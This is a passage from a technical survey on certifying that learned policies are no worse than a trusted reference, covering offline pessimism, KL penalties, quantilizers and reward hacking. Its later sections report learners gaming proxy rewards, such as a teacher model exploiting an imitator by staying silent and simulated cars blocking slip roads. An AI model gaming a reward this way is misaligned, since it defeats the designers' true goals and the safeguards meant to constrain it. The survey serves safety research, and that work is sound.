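where L is the win probability against π₀.

If the learner chooses from a short list of controllers and the judge is reliable, the company could meet this constraint with an existing algorithm, Conservative UCB, because each label is a visible reward of 0 or 1 with mean L, and the reference's mean is ½. With α = 0.1, the learner would have to run the reference nine times before its first experiment, as in the earlier example of a default worth 0.5.

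The informative fallback would not work under this constraint. MaxInP-BC can pair the baseline with any partner because its rule ignores the worse item, but here the partner is the car that the constraint is meant to protect. To be sure of meeting the standard, the learner has to run the reference against itself, which makes the label a coin flip.

This constraint would still permit frequent disasters. The controller described earlier, which crashes on one drive in five, wins 79 per cent of its comparisons, so it would add to the budget every time it ran.

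### Open problems

When there are too many controllers to test one by one, the learner has to predict the win probability of a controller it has never run. Deb and colleagues leave this problem open for comparisons of trajectories in a Markov decision process. In their setting, the learner's choices don't affect which items arrive next. A driving controller's actions do affect which situations it faces, and a safety certificate would have to account for that.

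Deb and colleagues also leave open a constraint that applies in every round instead of to the running total. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) meet such a constraint with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are visible and linear in known features. For comparisons, Deb and colleagues suggest requiring every displayed pair to meet the baseline's standard. If the better item still determined a pair's score, any pair containing the baseline would pass. If the pair were two real drives, the constraint would have to apply to the learner's drive as well.

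When preferences run in cycles, there may be no best item to measure scores against. Deb and colleagues suggest using the von Neumann winner instead. In the earlier cycle of controllers X, Y and Z, each controller wins exactly half of its comparisons with that winner, so the constraint would allow the learner to run any of them.

It is also unknown how much extra regret the constraint must add. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on it for visible rewards, but Deb and colleagues have no such bound for comparisons, so a better algorithm might avoid their factor of 1/α².

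## Certifying a policy from recorded data before it runs

An online budget limits how often untested controllers drive, but it doesn't keep them off the road. To keep them off entirely, a company can use recorded drives to search for a new controller on a computer, and deploy it only if the recordings show that it is at least as good as the approved one. Researchers call learning from a fixed set of recordings offline reinforcement learning. Its main difficulty is that the recordings are consistent with many models of traffic, and the company can't run experiments to find out which is true.

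### The largest worst-case advantage

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that rewards are known and estimate the transition probabilities from data. For each state and action, they also bound the total error in the estimated probabilities. The confidence set contains every model within these bounds. If V_M(π) is the value of policy π in model M, they choose

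π̂ = the policy π that maximises the minimum over M of V_M(π) − V_M(π₀).

The policy π̂ is never worse than the reference if the true model is in the set. The reference has an advantage of 0 over itself in every model, so its worst-case advantage is 0. The policy π̂ has the largest worst-case advantage of any policy, so its worst-case advantage is at least 0. Because the true model is in the set, the advantage of π̂ in that model is at least its worst-case advantage, and therefore at least 0.

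Both values come from the same model, which matters because the usual test compares the new policy's lowest plausible value with the reference's highest, and these may come from different models. Suppose a drive consists of a merge and then a junction. The recordings contain thousands of merges and show that a smoother merge is worth 1 more than the approved controller's. They contain few junction crossings, so the approved way of crossing could be worth 10 or −10.

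| Plausible model | Approved controller | Smoother merge, approved crossing | Smoother merge, new crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy junction | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Hard junction | −10 | −9 | −14 |

The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the smoother merge. It would even reject the approved controller as a replacement for itself, because −10 is less than 10. But the smoother merge with the approved crossing beats the approved controller by exactly 1 in each model, so the method of Petrik and colleagues accepts it. The new crossing would gain 3 in one model and lose 4 in the other, so the method keeps the approved crossing. The first two columns of values follow an example in the paper, and the third shows that the method changes behaviour only where the data are good enough.

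Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee an improvement. Suppose one change gains 1 in the first of two models and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change has a positive worst-case advantage, but choosing between them with a coin flip gains ½ on average in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the optimisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for a single given policy is NP-hard, because the same model has to determine the values of both that policy and the reference. The problem becomes tractable if the company knows exactly what follows from the reference's actions. Their practical algorithm therefore treats the estimated probabilities for those actions as exact. This is reasonable when the reference produced most of the data, but it may exclude the true model from the set, so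 the safety proof no longer applies.

Tests of this approximation used a simulated website, with results averaged over 40 runs, and a battery that buys and sells electricity at changing prices, averaged over five. On the website problem, the approximation improved on the reference even with few samples, while a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the reference. On the battery problem, the approximation gave the best results in most cases. The battery's physics was known, so only the movements between ten price levels had to be estimated.

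Without such knowledge, certifying a policy takes a lot of data. The paper's error bound for a state-action pair observed N times is √((2/N)·ln(SA·2^S/δ)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, five actions and δ = 0.1, an error bound of 0.1 requires about 15,600 observations of each pair, or 7.8 million in total.

### Why subtracting the reference helps

Most offline methods use absolute pessimism, which ranks policies by their lowest plausible value. This can replace a good reference with a worse policy. Suppose the approved controller is truly worth 5, but its plausible values given the data range from 3 to 7, and an alternative is worth 4 in every plausible model. Absolute pessimism picks the alternative, because 4 is more than 3. If the company used a narrower confidence set, in which the approved controller was worth between 4.5 and 5.5, it would keep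 that controller. The result depends on the width of the confidence set, which the company has to choose without running either controller.

Relative pessimism ranks policies by their lowest plausible advantage over the reference. For the alternative, this advantage is 4 − 7 = −3 with the wide set and 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 with the narrow one. Both are negative, so the company keeps the approved controller. A set that is wider than necessary can prevent an improvement, but it can't make the result worse than the reference.

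Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea without an explicit model of the dynamics. Their algorithm, ATAC, trains a policy against a critic, which is a function that estimates the value of each action. The reference is the policy that collected the data. The critic minimises

(average value of the learner's actions − average value of the recorded actions) + β × (inconsistency with the data),

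and the learner then maximises the difference in the first bracket. The true value function has no inconsistency, and for it the difference is proportional to the learner's true advantage. The critic's minimum therefore never overstates that advantage. If the learner copies the recorded behaviour, the difference is 0 for every critic, so the best policy has a true advantage of at least 0.

This argument works for any β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic need not fit the recorded rewards, and the learner imitates the recorded behaviour. Under absolute pessimism, a critic with β = 0 could give every policy the lowest possible value, leaving the learner no basis for choosing between them. With N recorded steps, the guarantee for ATAC holds up to errors of order 1/√N and β/N, plus an optimisation error, so β has to grow more slowly than N.

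In one simulated locomotion task, ATAC outperformed the recorded behaviour for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. But ATAC failed on data based on human demonstrations of hand movements. On one such dataset, for a pen-turning task, the recorded behaviour scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class could not represent the recorded behaviour. The proof requires that it can, because the learner must be able to copy the reference.

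### When the reference did not collect the data

A company may have recordings from human drivers or older controllers but little data on the approved controller. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to this case. Its method, ARMOR, uses the same objective as Petrik and colleagues but treats rewards as well as dynamics as uncertain. Its confidence set contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. The "no worse" proof is the same and does not depend on how the data were collected.

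In their toy example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1, but the data contain only moves to the left. A standard offline method goes left. If the reference always goes right, some plausible model gives it a high reward there. The learner has no data on moves to the right, so it must copy the reference to avoid falling far short of it in that model.

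Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a neural-network version of ARMOR on 14 datasets, with a reference trained to imitate experts. By their criterion, it was no worse than the reference on all 14 and strictly better on five. They counted overlapping confidence intervals as "no worse", which does not rule out a small loss. The theory also assumes the search finds the worst model, and they warn that the guarantee fails if the search is too weak.

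The guarantee can also hold without any improvement. If the reference is the best policy in even one plausible model, no policy has a positive advantage in that model, so the largest worst-case advantage is 0. To certify an improvement, the company needs enough data to rule out every model in which the reference is optimal. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that ARMOR can't improve on its own output for the same reason, so running it again on the same recordings gains nothing.

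### The same proof with preferences

If the recordings contain only pairwise judgements, subtracting the reference is also necessary because the labels don't determine the level of reward. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) propose FREEHAND, an algorithm that keeps every reward function that fits the judge's labels almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward exceeds that of a reference distribution of trajectories by the largest margin in the worst case among those functions. They recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the recorded pairs as the reference. If the approved controller always produced one side, it would be the natural choice.

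None of these papers states the corresponding result for win probability, but we can derive it in the same way. Let each model M contain a reward function and transition probabilities, and let L_M(π) be the win probability of π against π₀ in that model. Choose

π̂ = the policy π that maximises the minimum over M of L_M(π) − ½.

If the link function is symmetric, the reference wins half of its comparisons with itself, so L_M(π₀) = ½ in every model. The reference's worst-case margin is therefore 0, and π̂'s is at least 0. If the true model is in the set, L(π̂) is at least ½.

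This objective already measures each policy against π₀, and subtracting the reference's score of ½ doesn't change the ranking of policies, so absolute and relative pessimism are identical here. The usual test is also no longer too strict, because the reference's highest plausible score is ½ as well. In the merge and junction example, the smoother merge with the approved crossing scores 1 more than the reference in both models, so its certified win probability with the logistic link is 73 per cent.

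The certificate covers win probability, not expected reward, so it could approve the earlier controller that wins 79 per cent of its comparisons but crashes on one drive in five. FREEHAND's objective might reject that controller, depending on the lowest reward the company allows in the class of reward functions. The labels can't show how bad a crash is, so FREEHAND would use that lowest reward for a crash. If it is −1,000, the controller's worst-case advantage is −196.8 and the controller fails. If it is −10, the advantage is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 and the controller passes.

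Both versions depend on the true model being in the set. If a method builds the set to contain the true model with 95 per cent probability, the certificate holds with that probability, but only under the assumptions used to build the set. A set built from summer recordings may exclude the true behaviour of a car on ice. If all the judges share a bias, the set may exclude the ideal judge's rewards.

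### A practical method for preference data

FREEHAND's search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces the strict confidence set with penalties in an algorithm called Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP).

1. It fits a reward function and a model of the dynamics to the recorded pairs.
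2. It looks for rewards and dynamics that make the current policy's advantage over the reference small, with a penalty for moving away from the fitted versions.
3. It shifts the policy towards actions that do well under these pessimistic estimates, and returns to step 2.
4. It outputs a random mixture of all the policies from these rounds.

Wang and Zhou describe MCP as improving on an arbitrary reference policy, but their formal safety result compares the output only with the policy that collected the data. It also allows a shortfall, which shrinks as 1/√N with N recorded pairs. One part of the shortfall is proportional to the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. For logistic judges, that inverse is about 22,000 when total rewards can differ by 10. Ignoring other factors, this part of the bound then exceeds the whole range of rewards until the company has about 485 million pairs.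 If total rewards can differ by only 1, the threshold is 26 pairs. The penalties in the theorem also depend on how well the data cover the target policy, which a company would rarely know.

The experiments used eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs and three random seeds. MCP had the best average rank of six preference-based methods, at 2.25 compared with 2.81 for the runner-up. It had the highest success rate on four of the eight tasks at both data sizes, but did badly on others. In a sweeping task with 1,000 pairs, it succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the best method. These results don't test the safety result, because they compare MCP with other learning methods and not with the policy that collected the data. An ablation on a lever-pulling task is more relevant, because removing the comparison with the reference made learning unstable.

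### Repairing an unsafe reference

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained policy that earns high rewards but breaks safety limits, and uses preferences to make it safer. Across 12 simulated control tasks, the reference's safety cost ranged from 1.89 to 9.81, where anything above 1 is a violation, so a guarantee that a new policy is no worse than this reference would be of little use.

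PREFINE uses 100 safe and 20 unsafe recorded trajectories. At each state in a safe trajectory, the current policy proposes an alternative action, and training makes the recorded action more likely relative to the proposal. For unsafe trajectories, training favours the proposal instead. The loss measures both changes relative to the pretrained policy, and a second term rewards imitation of the safe recordings. Some of the training signal is wrong, because the proposal is not always worse than the recorded action in a safe trajectory or better than the one in an unsafe trajectory.

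After training, the average cost was within the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks, and the mean cost over all tasks fell from 5.65 to 0.36. But the reward was lower on 11 tasks, and the mean reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the method as retaining expert-level performance. In one task, where a ball has to run along a track, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

The PREFINE paper proves no bound on the cost or the loss of reward. PREFINE trains entirely on recorded data, but the evidence that its policies are safer comes from running them in a simulator after training. The preferences came from a numerical cost that separated safe trajectories from unsafe ones, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with human judges.

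### A pessimist with a mentor

Offline data may never be enough to certify an improvement. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised learner that can get the missing information by asking a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe, to act for it. Unlike the methods above, this learner acts in the world while it learns and receives numerical rewards.

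The learner assigns a probability to each possible model of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then plans for the worst of them. This absolute pessimism could, on its own, leave the learner worse off than the mentor. But at each step the learner also samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the sampled mentor would do better in the sampled world than the learner's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0.

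Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the learner's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that the learner asks the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the learner considers, and that the rewards the learner actually receives stay above some positive minimum.

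Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event, the learner can have a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't contradict this model before the event, so if β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set and causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The learner then either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the model's initial probability. If w is 0.001, then β = 0.99999 limits the risk to 1 per cent, while β = 0.99 gives no guarantee.

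Nobody has to describe the event in advance, but a program must be able to detect it within set limits on time and memory. The theorem applies to useful novelties as well as catastrophes, and it gives no protection against events that the mentor causes or repeats of events that have already happened. The performance result has no time limit, so the learner may do worse than the mentor for an unknown period. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in such general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo. They also say that the learner is computationally feasible only with very simple model classes.

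## Staying close to the reference's behaviour

A company can limit how differently a new policy behaves from the reference policy π₀, instead of certifying that it does at least as well. These are different requirements. Suppose the approved driving controller takes a particularly good route once in a thousand drives. A new controller that always takes this route may win most comparisons with the approved one while behaving very differently. A controller that copies the approved one but runs a red light on 1 per cent of drives instead of 0.1 per cent is worse, even though its behaviour is very close to the reference's.

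The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all behaviours x of π(x)·ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The controller that always takes the good route is at least ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the reference, while the one that runs more red lights is only 0.014 nats away. The divergences at individual decisions add up over a whole drive, so 0.001 nats per decision comes to 6 nats over 6,000 decisions.

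### Reward minus a penalty

The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If an episode is a single choice, such as a language model's response to a prompt, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose the reference chooses a smooth manoeuvre worth 1 in 10 per cent of cases and an ordinary one worth 0 in the rest. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the smooth manoeuvre 23 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.2 it does so 94 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy, so pairwise comparisons give enough information to find it.

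This formula doesn't apply directly to whole drives, because a controller doesn't control the traffic.

The policy's shortfall also has a simple form, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses to interpret recent results:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*).

KL-regularised regret is the sum of these shortfalls. It measures how far the learner is from π*, which is a compromise between reward and closeness to π₀.

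### Logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a simple algorithm keeps this regret very low. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits a reward function to all past labels by maximum likelihood.
2. It computes the best regularised policy for that reward function, without adding a bonus for uncertainty.
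3. It draws one response from this policy and one from π₀, and the judge compares them.

The objective compares the policy with the reference and also keeps the policy close to it. Regret after T rounds is of order log T, multiplied by the eluder dimension and a factor that depends on β. For 10,000 rounds, ln T is about 9, while √T is 100.

The algorithm needs no bonus because the penalty stops it from abandoning any response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the reference's probability. With β = 1, the learner tries every response at least 37 per cent as often as the reference does. In small simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, regret was slightly higher than that of optimistic algorithms.

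In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound. They first show that the regret in a round is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the reward estimate. They then use the limited difference between policies to show that data from all earlier rounds remain relevant, so this error shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T. For judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result is of order

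(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With β = 1, the factor that depends on β is about 7. With β = 0.1 it is about 4.9 billion, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of rounds.

An optimistic algorithm has a better guarantee when the penalty is weak. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order min(d/β, √(dT)), where d is the eluder dimension. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with visible rewards, three contexts and three actions, greedy sampling had lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but the optimistic algorithm did better when it was weak.

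*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) shows that optimism can also achieve logarithmic regret when each judge's label is randomly flipped with a known probability to protect privacy. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the learner needs about four times as many labels as it would without flipping.

### Why this regret cannot be compared with win-probability regret

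The penalty makes learning easier because small errors in the estimated reward cause very small losses. Suppose two options differ in reward by 0.1, the reference picks each half the time, and the learner estimates the size of the difference correctly but reverses the order. Without a penalty, the learner always picks the worse option and loses 0.1. With β = 1, it picks the better option 47.5 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 52.5 per cent, and loses 0.005. If the difference and the error are both halved, the loss halves without the penalty but falls to a quarter with it.

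Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t, so losses proportional to the error add up to about √T, while losses proportional to its square add up to about log T. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage is not specific to KL. It proves regret of order (log T)² for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount), provided the available options cover the feature space well enough.

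Learners can rank in opposite orders under KL-regularised regret and win-probability regret, so a logarithmic bound on the first is not an improvement on Shi and colleagues' √K bound on the second. In the example with the smooth manoeuvre and β = 1, the best regularised policy chooses that manoeuvre only 23 per cent of the time. A learner that runs this policy for a thousand episodes has no KL-regularised regret, but its win-probability regret is 177 and its reward regret is 768. A learner that always chooses the smooth manoeuvre over the same number of episodes has a KL-regularised regret of 1,461, but no win-probability or reward regret.

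Kang studies a third measure, the reward lost by using only the response that the learned reward function ranks highest. If the best response beats the others by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers, the expected total loss stays bounded however long learning continues. The learner can therefore identify the best response while it is still adjusting the probabilities of the others.

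### How much more likely a rare event can become

If the reference never does something, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it never does it either. Events that are merely rare under the reference have much weaker protection. Let p be an event's probability under π₀ and q its probability under the new policy. Grouping all behaviours into those that include the event and those that don't can only reduce the divergence, so

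KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A policy reaches this limit if it makes the event more likely and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. For an event with a chance of one in a million, setting the right-hand side equal to the KL budget gives the following values.

| KL budget in nats | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
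| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A budget of 5 nats allows the new policy to cause the event in about 41 per cent of episodes. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability, so making the event 410,000 times as likely adds only ln 410,000 = 12.9 nats for each episode in which it happens, and the budget limits the average over all episodes.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that maximises J is safer than this, because it can make no behaviour more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference does. With β = 0.2, the probability of the one-in-a-million event stays below about one in 6,700, but with β = 0.1 it could still reach 2.2 per cent. This protection depends on bounded rewards and on how well the learner solves the optimisation problem, whereas the table applies to any policy within the budget.

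### Sampling from the reference's better actions

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that directly limits how likely rare events can become. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by estimated reward and keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability. It then samples from these in the same proportions as the reference would. Setting q = 1 reproduces the reference, and a smaller q puts more weight on the estimated reward.

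Under a quantilizer, no event can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With q = 0.01, an event with a chance of one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100 = 4.6 nats. A KL limit of the same size would allow other policies to raise the event's chance to 38 per cent.

The same argument limits harm that the estimated reward leaves out. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the reference distribution. This bound holds only if costs are never negative, since otherwise a large hidden benefit from one action could conceal a large hidden harm from another. The bound is useful only if the reference's expected cost is low. *When to use quantilization* motivates this condition by arguing that people may forget to penalise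 some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the hidden part of the reward can only lower an action's value, and its average under the reference is limited, quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance.

The guarantee is weak for harms that are not rare. If the reference does something harmful on 1 per cent of occasions and the reward estimate ranks those actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only harmful actions.

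Quantilizing gives a weaker guarantee when decisions are repeated. If a controller quantilizes each of 20 decisions separately with q = 0.01, the limit on the whole drive is a factor of 100²⁰, which is too large to be useful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

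### When the reference is only an imitation

The trusted policy is often not available as a program. A pretrained language model, for instance, approximates the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such an imitator may not keep the learner close to the people it imitates.

Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

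Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. An ideal Bayesian imitator assigns probability to many hypotheses about the people it imitates, including one in which they behave normally until some new event and then do whatever maximises the learner's reward. No past observation contradicts this hypothesis, so it keeps some probability. If the extra rule takes 20 bits to describe, the hypothesis is at most about a million times less probable than the normal one. Once the event happens, the learner can adopt this behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data help only by making the simplest event that has not yet occurred more complicated, and this happens extremely slowly.

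In their experiment, a language model played a teacher that was rewarded when a simulated student replied with positive sentiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the reference. With a budget of 20 nats for 256 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silent turns, and continuing the pattern used almost none. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent for a larger share of its turns.

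Even with a budget of 10 nats, many of the teacher's turns were empty. That budget allows the learner to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often, so the learner was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent.

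The experiment shows a learner exploiting a simple pattern in an imitator, but it doesn't fully test the theorem, because the theorem is about an ideal reasoner that nobody can build and the learner's silence isn't a catastrophe. The objection is also weaker for a company whose approved controller is a program whose action probabilities the company can calculate directly.

Total variation distance, another common measure, would be a worse safeguard. A limit of 0.1 would let the learner move 10 per cent of its probability to actions that the reference never takes.

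Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the people. If the true model is among these, the imitator never overstates the probability of an action. A learner within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner can ask a person for help. In theory these requests become rare, but no practical version of the imitator exists for large models.

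### Rewards with extreme errors

KL regularisation can also fail when the reference is exactly right but the learned reward is not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true value plus error. If the errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get enormous learned reward with almost no divergence from the reference, but no more true value than the reference.

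Suppose that, under the reference policy, the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for large t. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t increases the average learned reward by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats when t = 1,000 but only 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000, because far fewer extreme scores are needed to achieve the same average.

The result is more favourable if error and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the true value of the best regularised policy without limit. It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value, because if only mediocre responses have large errors, selecting for very high scores mostly selects mediocre responses.

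Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary text were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input in 1 per cent of responses would have increased the divergence from the reference by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that these models probably don't have the problem, but they couldn't search all possible inputs, and later reward models may differ.

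A bounded reward, such as win probability or the logistically shaped reward discussed earlier, prevents this kind of failure. But Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. A trading program with a bounded reward would have little reason to avoid enormous losses, the same problem that win probability has with crashes.

### Reward hacking as falling below the reference

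*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the reference. The learner optimises a proxy reward, which counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference.

In one simulation, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But a learner that maximises average speed blocks the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

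They propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is the average under π of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1. KL grows with the logarithm of this ratio, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. The table compares three limits, and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 only just meets each of them.

| Limit on the new policy | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| χ² at most 99 | 1% |
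| No behaviour more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

A χ² penalty also deals with the heavy-tailed example. The policy that costs 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty looks at the probabilities of actions in each state, but small changes in action can gradually lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. With both changes, they prove that

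true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where each gain is relative to the reference and measured in standard deviations of the reference's rewards. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement.

The company will find r hard to estimate, because it doesn't observe the true reward. Treat each drive as a single choice, and suppose the proxy captures ordinary differences between drives perfectly, with a standard deviation of 1, but ignores crashes. If a crash is worth −1,000 and happens once in a million drives, the true value of r is 0.71. A sample of 10,000 recorded drives has a 99 per cent chance of containing no crash. If it contains none, the company would estimate r = 1 even with perfect measurements of the true reward on those drives, and the theory would recommend no penalty.

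*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. Its method optimises for the least favourable reward that the assumed correlation allows, so it still depends on r.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared true rewards in several simulations. The table gives the median of five runs, and higher values are better. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Comparing actions in that case is equivalent to comparing state–action visits.

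| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on state–action visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on state–action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

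Without a penalty, the learner fell far below the reference in every case. Comparing visits instead of actions made a large difference for glucose, while replacing KL with χ² usually helped only a little. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward. A company couldn't choose it that way, but χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths.
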